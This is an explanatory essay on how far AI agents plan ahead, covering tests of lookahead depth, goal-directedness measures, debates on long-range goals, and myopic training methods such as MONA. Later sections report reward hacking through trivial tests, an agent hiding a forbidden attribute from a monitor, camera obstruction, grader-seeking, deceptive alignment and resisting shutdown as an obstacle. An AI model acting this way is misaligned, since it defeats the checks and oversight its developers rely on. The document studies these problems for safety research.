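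Poor structure also did little measurable harm within the test. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.018) and a weak correlation with that stage's cost (0.167). An agent planning several stages ahead solely to pass the tests would therefore have gained little by keeping its code tidy. The harm could be much larger over years of maintenance, but these problems have at most eight stages. Researchers could separate myopia from missing incentives by telling agents about the later stages in advance and scoring them on the final one.

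### What better step accuracy would fix

Better step accuracy directly reduces slips, and the formula for H shows how large the benefit can be. It would not fix a choice that the agent gets wrong because the consequences lie beyond its reach. Suppose a task has 100 routine steps and one early fork, and the agent takes the right path at the fork with probability q. Its chance of success is then

$$q \times p^{100}.$$

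With q = 0.2, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the success rate from 7% to 18%. Even if every routine step succeeded, the rate would be only 20%. At myopic traps like those Wang and colleagues studied, q may be well below one half because the wrong path looks better at first. To raise q, the agent needs deeper lookahead or a better estimate of where each path leads.

Fewer slips will reduce random inconsistency if slips are causing the runs to differ. But an agent that merges duplicate customer records in one run and keeps them in another may carry out both choices perfectly. A clear rule about duplicates might make it choose the same way each time, but more accurate copying won't.

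An agent whose goal has changed can do more harm as its individual steps become more accurate. An agent that deletes records to make two totals match will do more damage if it never makes a mistake that stops it or alerts someone.

A longer time horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent looks further ahead. If slips cause most of an agent's failures, cutting the slip rate to a tenth makes its 50% time horizon about ten times as long, even if its lookahead depth doesn't change.

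## Which tests can tell the two apart?

### One record fits every horizon

A complete record of what an agent does in one environment can't show how far ahead it looks. Suppose that the agent follows a fixed policy π, and give each action the score

$$\hat{u}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A stepwise greedy policy that uses this score makes the same choices as the agent without simulating anything. If the agent's choices also depend on its past, the observer can include that past in the state. If the same numbers are treated as rewards, the agent earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so its behaviour is also optimal for every discount factor γ from 0 to just below 1. The record therefore fits a myopic objective and a far-sighted one equally well.

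Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, have long known about this problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit a policy observed in a single environment. One of them gives every action the same reward, which makes any behaviour optimal.

With real agents, too, accuracy alone does not always show which kind of planning was used. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared language-model agents that planned one step at a time with agents that planned the whole task in advance and replanned only when needed. Neither kind was consistently more accurate on questions that required several calls to software tools, although planning in advance used far fewer tokens.

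Changing the environment, the goal or the delay before a payoff can distinguish the two, because explanations that predict the same actions in the old situation may predict different ones in the new situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing agents pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. Their result applies to agents that gain a small bonus for keeping their choices random. The horizon itself can be harder to infer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons, and shows that simple extensions of a standard method may assign several of them the same discount factor.

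Observers also have to make their predictions before the test, because afterwards they can always add entries to the greedy score table until it fits the new actions too. The other way to tell the two apart is to examine the mechanism directly.

### Moving the payoff further away

The most direct test is to lengthen the delay between a choice and its payoff. An agent with a lookahead depth of four and uninformative leaf values should do well at delays of up to four steps and fail abruptly beyond that. If slips cause the failures instead, success should decline gradually, as in the step-accuracy formula.

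In an invented example, an agent makes 50 attempts at each of four delays. A depth-limit model predicts a success rate of 0.9 up to a delay of 4 and 0.2 beyond it. A slip model predicts $0.95^d$ at delay d. If a model predicts success rate p and the agent succeeds s times out of 50, the log-likelihood of that result is

$$s \ln p + (50 - s)\ln(1-p),$$

plus a constant that is the same for both models. The model with the higher total explains the data better.

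| Delay | Successes | Predicted by depth limit | Predicted by slips | Log-likelihood advantage of depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 45 | 45.1 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 44 | 45 | 40.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 36.8 | 26.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 33.2 | 22.6 |

The totals are −85.3 for the depth limit and −135.0 for slips, a difference of about 50. The data are therefore about 4 × 10²¹ times as probable under the depth-limit model. With the best-fitting slip rate, about 12.5% per step, the difference is still about 21. Nearly all of the evidence comes from delays 6 and 8, so a test that stopped at delay 4 would have provided almost no evidence for either model.

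A familiar task could hide the same limit. If the agent has practised the task many times, its leaf values may already reflect a payoff eight steps away, just as the driver's table of minutes reflects distant streets. The agent would then succeed about 45 times out of 50 at every delay while still looking only four steps ahead. Measuring lookahead depth therefore requires a task whose payoffs the agent's experience doesn't already cover.

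Success can also drop for reasons other than limited lookahead, because longer tasks usually differ from shorter ones in several ways. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. The model chose optimal moves less often when it was further from the goal. But distant goals are more common on large grids, and once the researchers controlled for grid size and the number of obstacles, distance had a significant effect only on the larger grids.

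Researchers can separate delay from the number of decisions by adding steps at which the agent has nothing to decide. These steps move the payoff further beyond a fixed lookahead depth without giving the agent more chances to choose wrongly.

### Blocking the route and changing the goal

Closing the usual route tests whether an agent is repeating a fixed sequence. Where the agent changes course also gives some information about how far ahead it looks, as with the driver who turns only when the closed bridge is two or three streets away.

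A different kind of test, which animal researchers call *outcome devaluation*, changes the value of the goal. A rat learns to press a lever for food, then eats until it is full. It should now stop pressing if it presses because it wants the food, but continue if it presses out of habit. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes running the test without delivering any food, so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings food it doesn't want.

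In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) outline a version of the outcome devaluation test for AI agents. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then make the outcome worthless. They could announce this or change the reward silently in a separate phase. Testing both copies would show whether long training had made the behaviour less sensitive to its outcome. It may not have this effect, since Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through long training.

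An agent can pass a devaluation test without looking ahead when it chooses. In the *successor representation*, an agent stores how often it expects to visit each state later, with distant visits discounted:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\right], \qquad V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')R(s').$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the agent is in state s′ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a corridor leads from A through B to C, which holds a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. The agent stores M(A, C) = 0.81, so A is worth 8.1. If it learns that the reward at C is gone, the value of A falls to zero at once. But if it learns while standing at B that the door to C is locked, it updates only the entries for B. It still values A at 8.1, so it will set off for C again.

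In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017), Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated both tests in small mazes. The agents learned about each change only where it occurred, and the researchers then checked which route the agents would take from the start.

| What the agent uses | Adjusts to a new reward | Adjusts to a blocked route |
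|---|---|---|
| stored value of each place, with one step of lookahead | no | no |
| stored expectations of future visits | yes | no |
| model of single steps, used to plan when choosing | yes | yes |

Passing both tests is therefore much stronger evidence of planning than passing either alone. It still doesn't show that the agent plans far ahead, because an agent that looks only three steps ahead can handle a barrier two steps away. A test for longer planning needs a change that affects which action is best now through consequences well beyond the agent's suspected lookahead depth.

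Language models pose a further problem because their training data includes descriptions of such experiments. Schulz and Scheuber suggest having models from other developers predict the result from a description of the test. If those models predict it correctly, the tested model may be reproducing what people have written about habits and goals.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a similar test that could be repeated many times. On each of 201 trials, 17 people first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other had the opposite odds. Each screen offered two further options, which paid either money or nothing. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

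The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Say a person chooses the "pink" symbol, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen and wins. Someone who simply repeats rewarded choices will choose the pink symbol again. A planner will be more inclined to switch, because the other symbol leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the planner's estimate for blue from 0.5 to 0.6 and pink stays at 0.5, the two symbols are worth

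$$\text{pink: } 0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.6=0.53, \qquad \text{blue: } 0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.6=0.57.$$

People combined planning with repeating rewarded choices. A reward made them more likely overall to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight was 61% for repeating rewarded choices and 39% for planning.

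This result rules out reinforcement alone, but habit can also look like planning here. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that, under certain conditions, strategies without a model of the task can look as if they have one. A person could learn the rule "when blue has been giving rewards, choose the second symbol" and apply it without thinking ahead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that blocks this strategy by occasionally swapping which symbol usually leads to which screen. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found that planning does not earn people more in the original task, so they have little reason to plan there.

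The task is also a poor test of how far ahead an agent plans. An agent can pass by considering only one transition, from the first choice to the next screen. Daw and colleagues note that testing whether an agent plans only one step ahead would require longer sequences. A version for AI agents could put six or eight transitions between the first choice and the reward, with new symbols and wording to make it harder for a language model to recognise the experiment.

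### Interruptions, end dates and thinking time

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks in a simulated environment. The tower collapsed when it reached a set height, and the model could then give up or start again. A model that rebuilds is not just carrying out a fixed list of actions, but repeated short lookahead can produce the same persistence as long-horizon pursuit, because an agent that recalculates at every step works from the current state, even after a collapse.

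An interruption is more informative if it erases the agent's memory but leaves its surroundings unchanged. An agent that replans from scratch should continue as before, while one that relies on a stored plan should lose its place, as the Sokoban network did when researchers erased its path channels. However, an agent can sometimes infer its earlier plan from half-finished work. Researchers should therefore interrupt it when its surroundings fit two plans, such as when the blocks already in place could be part of either of two towers.

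Researchers can test whether distant consequences affect an agent's current choices by changing the end date they announce. Suppose an investment pays off after 40 steps, and researchers tell one copy of the agent that the project ends in 20 steps and another that it ends in 60. If the agent plans far enough ahead, only the second copy should invest. If it looks only ten steps ahead and its leaf values don't depend on the end date, both copies will make the same choice.

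A language model might also hurry because a deadline is near, without considering the investment. To control for this, researchers can give other copies of the model the same dates but attach them to an unrelated project. The instructions also have to make clear that results at the end count. Otherwise, an agent may ignore the distant payoff because its objective doesn't include it, even though the agent calculates that far ahead.

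Varying an agent's thinking time can show whether it calculates when it chooses. If extra time lets the agent in the invented example look further ahead, the drop in its success rate should move from a delay of four steps to perhaps six. If the extra time only helps it avoid slips, its success rate at short delays should rise, but the drop should stay at four steps.

An agent that gains nothing from extra time may still be planning, because it may have done the work earlier. Russek and colleagues discuss agents that replay past experience between choices and use it to update their stored values. With enough replay, these agents can respond to a changed reward as a planner would, without simulating anything at the moment of choice. Researchers can check for such replay by testing one copy of the agent immediately after the reward changes and another after a pause.

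### Measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to turn the question of whether an agent pursues a goal into a number. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system that moves around a grid. As a "device", it reacts in fixed ways to the square in front of it and its own last move. As an "agent", it usually takes the best route to one of four balloons. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

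$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions}) = \frac{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{actions}\mid\text{device})}.$$

For a system that went straight to a balloon, the result favoured the agent description by more than 900 to 1. For systems that ran in circles or followed walls, it strongly favoured the device description. When a system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the result still favoured the agent description, provided that the description allowed for occasional changes of goal.

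Orseau and colleagues point out that a purely reactive system can be naturally described as an agent. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without tree search and is much easier to describe as trying to win than as a long list of weights. The method can therefore give a high score to a system that does no search. Adding a third description, a planner with a fixed lookahead depth, would make the method more useful for measuring reach.

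MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a goal expressed as a utility function U, they consider policies $\pi_\beta$ that favour better actions more strongly as β rises. In a standard sequential decision problem, their measure is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

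where |A| is the number of available actions. The score is the improvement in prediction over a random guess. If a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69.

The equivalence problem affects the measure when the goal can be about the agent's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score, because the goal of "doing what it did" predicts its actions perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up.

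Their theorem about intermediate goals implies that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its behaviour must look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting until next week. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing any later goal. A high score for next week would be better evidence of long-horizon pursuit, though it still wouldn't show whether the agent looks a week ahead or repeats a short lookahead with good leaf values.

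Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

$R_\pi$ is the model's actual result, and the other two terms are the results it would get by acting at random and by fully using its abilities. The researchers estimate the full-ability result from separate subtasks. Suppose random pairs of blocks make towers averaging 15 cm, and a model reaches 16.2 cm when its measuring skill should let it reach 16.8 cm. Its score is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. In the experiments, every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

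The scores are of limited interest now, because the researchers ran the models in March and April 2025 and the four tasks behind the scores used at most five blocks. A more lasting problem is that the score doesn't show how far ahead a model looks, whether or not the subtasks measure planning ability. If they don't, a model that plans badly may appear to lack motivation. If they do, a model with a very short lookahead can still score 1 by making full use of the planning ability it has.

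*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measurement of goal-directedness can be objective, whether it uses behaviour or a model's internal states. That may be right about goals in general, since much depends on what the observer counts as a goal. But lookahead depth is a narrower property, and a claim that an agent looks four steps ahead can be tested against its predictions for particular delays.

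### Combining behaviour, internal evidence and intervention

Arghal and colleagues combined all three kinds of evidence in their grid experiments. They trained a probe on the agent's activations to predict its next ten moves. Before the agent had written its reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time and all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time. After the reasoning, accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5%, but accuracy for sequences of five or more moves fell.

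Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes often repeat the same direction. A probe trained on the map alone, like the control in the Sokoban study, would be a better baseline. Activation patching also left the role of these plans uncertain. It changed the agent's moves only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer.

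An agent with a faulty map can make bad choices however far ahead it looks, and these errors are easy to mistake for the effects of short lookahead. The researchers used another probe to reconstruct the map that the model seemed to have in its activations. On average, about 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on that map.

A researcher testing a new agent could proceed in this order:

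1. **Write down the predictions.** For each explanation, such as habit, slips, a fixed lookahead depth or long-horizon pursuit, state what the agent should do in every test.
2. **Measure success at different delays.** Use an unfamiliar task, check that the agent understands the situation, and vary the delay separately from the number of decisions.
3. **Change something distant.** Block a route or replace the goal beyond the point where success dropped, and record when the agent first changes course.
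4. **Compare actions with stated plans.** *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a program to check whether an agent's actions keep to the structure of its declared plan, since an agent can also succeed through memorisation or chance.
5. **Look for the plan inside.** Train probes on the agent's activations and compare them with probes that see only the input. A failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. In almost all of the tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, a probe applied early in the reasoning found the answer less often than the model did when it had to answer immediately.
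6. **Alter the plan and leave the surroundings alone.** Change the activations, delete the deeper lines of the reasoning trace or edit the agent's notes, and see whether several later actions follow the altered plan. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.

Suppose the agent in the invented example ignores a barrier when it is six steps away and responds only when it is four steps away, and probes find its next four moves but not its fifth. If changing the fourth planned move alters its present choice, all three results support a lookahead depth of about four. An agent engaged in long-horizon pursuit should respond to the barrier as soon as it learns of it, if the barrier changes which move is best now.

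Behavioural and internal tests may also give conflicting results. Leela's network often found a winning line internally and then played a different move. Such an agent's past behaviour is the better guide to what it will do in familiar situations, but the internal evidence is a reason to test it in unfamiliar ones, where it may act on a longer plan than it has shown before.

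## Could short-horizon systems add up to an agent with long-range goals?

Each agent working on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem handled one mathematical statement at a time, while a shared graph tracked the whole proof. The project pursued a distant goal, though no single agent needed to. People had chosen that goal and could stop the work. Such a system would be more worrying if it acquired a distant goal that nobody had given it, either because many short calculations happened to add up to one or because training on long tasks favoured it.

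### Does long-range strategy give AI an advantage?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a program or even a win at chess. A strategy to raise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence before the company carries it out.

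Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems with long-term goals may exist, but doubt that only such systems will be powerful. An AI that tried to take control would face people equipped with short-term AI, so it would need a large advantage in strategy. Barak and Edelman expect that advantage to be small, mainly because the world is hard to predict. Better weather models, for example, help a great deal for the next few days, but far enough ahead, even the best model does no better than a simple average.

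They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for doctors, who earned a third as much. This suggests that companies look for more than test scores in their leaders, but it is weak evidence about AI, especially about a system whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

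A better objection is that unpredictability mainly hurts plans that are fixed in advance. A company that can't forecast next year may still beat its rivals by responding better to each month's news. Receding-horizon control works the same way, so an agent could pursue a distant outcome without predicting much of the path to it. A reader of the essay adds that an AI would need to find only one long strategy that people can't match.

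Later results partly support Barak and Edelman. AI agents have done better at mathematics and programming than at management. On Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, they still earn far less than a strong human strategy could, and the real businesses they ran lost money. However, scores on the simulation doubled within a year, so the gap may not last.

Another part of their case is weaker now than it was in 2022, when they wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They also gave a reason to expect this to continue. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.5% of attempts survive 50 steps and 0.003% survive 100, so a learner has almost no successes to learn from. Developers have since avoided much of this problem by starting from language models that already succeed fairly often. Reinforcement learning is now a standard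 way to train these models for reasoning and coding.

### Does ability at long tasks require wanting something?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Wanting in this sense is close to long-horizon pursuit and implies nothing about feelings.

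Soares argues that hard, long tasks require such behaviour because nobody can write out the whole plan beforehand. For example, a research project with 20 experiments, each with two possible results, has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of results. The researcher has to plan again after each experiment, and will reach the intended discovery only if every new plan is still meant to lead to it.

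According to Soares, a system may pursue a different outcome from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people came to want food, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. A system that is good at getting around obstacles could treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

In the discussion of Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system good at finding the action that leads to X might be just as good at finding the action that leads to Y. Its user could then change what it pursues by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to change what a system pursues. Another commenter saw no reason why a user couldn't ask for the best next action again after each surprise, which would be chained lookahead with a person supplying the goal at every step.

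A program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step towards X will pursue X persistently, even if the model has no preference between X and Y. The disagreement is therefore largely about where the goal is stored. Someone can edit a goal kept in a prompt or a file, but editing the prompt may not be enough if training has built the goal into the model.

Language-model agents so far fit Christiano's description fairly well. They take their goals from their instructions and sometimes, as the experiments on inherited goal drift showed, from the record of earlier work. Their results also support Soares's claim that persistence and ability at long tasks go together. The vending agents of early 2025 gave up over a late delivery, while newer ones cope with cheating suppliers for a simulated year. But nobody tried to take the goal away from the agent in those tests, so they provide little evidence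 about whether it would resist losing it.

One commenter tried to make the dispute testable by predicting, with 70% confidence, that by December 2025 AI could write novels at least as good as the typical novel in an American bookstore. The commenter expected that AI could do this without being generally goal-directed. Others replied that the real disagreement was over what it means for such a system to remain a mere tool, which the prediction didn't define.

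Even if Soares is right about persistence, disaster need not follow. A later review of Soares's post points out that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could prevail when the two conflict. People often put integrity ahead of finishing a task. Developers could also keep humans in the loop instead of building systems that complete long tasks alone, though they would have to resist economic pressure.

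### Does greater intelligence bring less coherence?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questions whether very capable systems will pursue any single goal. Acting only to achieve one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on behaviour, and should become harder as a system grows more complex. Sohl-Dickstein therefore expects more intelligent agents to be less coherent, and calls this the *hot mess theory*. According to Anthropic's description of the original evidence, experts separately ranked people, animals, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence and by coherence, and judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent.

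These judgements may combine different ideas of coherence. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* agrees that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but notes that it is also far more capable. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings. A large company whose departments work against each other may still change a city more than a small company with one clear purpose.

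The later measurements of models' errors only partly fit the theory. Errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer, but on easy questions larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. Results on long tasks are some evidence against the theory, because the leading models on Vending-Bench 2 act more steadily than weaker earlier models did. Developers have good commercial reasons to train for such steadiness, so even if intelligence alone tends to make agents less coherent, training may more than offset this.

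### Proposals to keep systems myopic

Several researchers have proposed limiting a system's horizon on purpose. In 2014 Christiano described an *approval-directed agent*, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. The agent doesn't choose actions for their results. If it saves money for next year, it does so because the overseer would approve, and it has no reason of its own to protect the savings from the overseer.

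Evan Hubinger is interested in myopia as a possible way to prevent deception. A model might behave well during training only so that it can pursue another goal afterwards. This strategy makes sense only if the model cares about what happens after the current training episode, so a myopic model, which cares only about its present answer, has no reason to use it. It is hard to make a model myopic and to confirm that it is, because myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition.

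Abram Demski's idea of *partial agency* covers more than short time horizons. A partial agent optimises through some channels and leaves others alone. A forecaster, for instance, should become more accurate by revising its forecasts, not by changing the world to match them. If it predicts a bank run and the prediction frightens customers into withdrawing their money, the forecast comes true. Using such opportunities can improve a system's score, so Demski asks how a learning process could reliably produce systems that ignore them.

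### How MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, applies a version of the approval idea. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

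Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high reward later, whatever the route. MONA instead trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Approval can come from human ratings, a hand-written rule, another AI model or something as elaborate as a prediction market.

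One of the three test environments involves programming. The agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The reward for the first step depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem well. With some invented numbers, the choice at the first step looks like this:

| Tests the agent writes | Immediate reward | Expected reward for the program | Approval | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
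|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy. Under MONA, the program's later reward does not affect the choice of tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

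The loan environment tests whether an agent will hide its reasoning. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrites a loan application and then decides whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality helps predict the correct decision, but the agent isn't supposed to use it, and a monitor looks for any mention of it in the rewritten text. With ordinary training, the agent learned to encode the nationality in a form the monitor missed. MONA removed the incentive to do this, because encoding the nationality increases the reward only at the next step.

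These two environments have only two steps each. The third, the grid world where an agent can obstruct a camera and deliver an extra block, has longer sequences of actions but uses very simple agents. The experiments are good evidence that the method works as intended on a small scale, but they do not test it on a language model that works for hours.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent, when it acts, has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Asking it to explain itself before the overseer decides may make this worse, since a persuasive explanation can earn approval for a bad action.

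The method is also less useful when a single step covers a lot of work. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings. If the agent writes an entire program before either happens, the overseer has to judge the whole program at once, and the method doesn't limit how far ahead the agent can plan within that step.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, where giving up some performance may be worthwhile. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

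### When a far-sighted judge scores a myopic learner

A short-horizon learner may act as if it had the horizon of whoever scores it. Suppose the approval for an action equals the discounted value of the best possible future from the next state. Choosing the action with the highest approval at each step is then optimal, as it is with exact leaf values. An agent trained myopically would behave exactly like one with an unlimited horizon, because the approval already accounts for long-term consequences.

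The important difference is how the overseer arrives at the value. In the camera environment, ordinary training assigns a high value to states in which the camera is blocked, because obstructing it has led to extra reward. An overseer who judges in advance sees no good reason to block a camera and gives the action no credit. If the overseer waits to see the total reward before approving, information about the successful hack gets back into training. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can then occur even though the agent optimises only one step at a time. Noisy approval was less of a problem, as long as it didn't depend on outcomes.

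A model might also adopt its judge's long-term goals. To predict whether a far-sighted judge will approve of an action, a capable model may have to predict the action's effects years later. In training, a model whose goal is immediate approval and one whose goal is the future its judge has in mind would mostly choose the same actions, so their scores would hardly differ. They might act differently after the judge makes a mistake, or when nobody is judging. The proof about incentives covers only what the training objective rewards, so it doesn't show which of these models training will produce.

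### Horizons that training imposes and horizons that agents adopt

An agent's horizon can come from the length of its training episodes, from its instructions, or from aims it acquired in some other way. A model trained on tasks of a few hours can be told to run a business for a year. Its horizon then comes from the prompt and can end when the prompt is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also mention that developers might give a model a character that leads it to pursue reward hacks its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

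Barak and Edelman expect the training objective to matter most. In their example, which closely resembles MONA's programming environment, an AI programmer earns a separate reward for each task and later writes the tests for its own future tasks. They say it would not sacrifice today's score to make tomorrow's tests easier, because training never rewarded it for a total over several tasks. They point out that GPT-3, an early language model, didn't begin every text by repeating "blah" endlessly, although this would soon have made the text very easy to predict. It had learned to predict the next token of human text, not to make later tokens predictable.

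The MONA experiments partly support this reasoning. Agents learned to write trivial tests when training added up the rewards of both steps, but not when it treated the steps separately. But this also means that Barak and Edelman's reassurance depends on training objectives being short. Developers who reward an agent for the result of a long task give it a reason to sacrifice early steps for later ones.

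### Does training on long and varied tasks favour far-reaching aims?

Training can spread a trait that it never rewards directly. Let z be 1 if a model's output shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose an update multiplies the probability of each output by a factor w, followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average of z then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

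This is a simple form of the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. The trait becomes more common if outputs with it tend to receive larger factors, whatever the reason.

For example, suppose half of a model's attempts at a task involve planning far ahead, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If an update multiplies the probability of successful attempts by 1.1 and of failed ones by 0.9, the share of far-sighted attempts rises from 50% to 51%. Repeated updates on this one task can raise that share only to about 60%, because by then nearly every remaining attempt succeeds. But if the habit carries over to a new task where it helps by the same amount, training there raises the share to 69%. After ten such tasks it is about 98%, whereas a skill that works on only one task is reinforced only by training on that task.

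*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a very simple simulated policy. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the trait was correlated with quality. As the equation predicts, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring such training pressures and tests it on several models and training pipelines. *Physics of RL*, a toy model, examines how variety in training affects *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant in the toy model even if it is very rare at first. When variety and initial frequency are plotted on logarithmic scales,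 the boundary where reward-seeking becomes dominant is roughly a straight line, so making reward-seeking rarer by some factor can be offset by increasing variety by another fixed factor. A commenter on *Physics of RL* wanted the model to include some disadvantage to reward-seeking, which seems reasonable because thinking about the grader takes effort that a learned skill doesn't need.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training, and taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training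 was different and probably much smaller, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

A model can also seek reward without having a long-range goal. If it cares only about its score on the current task, it plans no further than the moment of grading. Longer tasks would extend that horizon from minutes to days, but not beyond the task. Training would favour a longer-range goal only if that goal made the model do better during the task. A model that wants to be deployed so that it can pursue some later goal might score very well, but so might one that simply wants to do the task properly. In that case, the scores alone would do little to favour one over the other.

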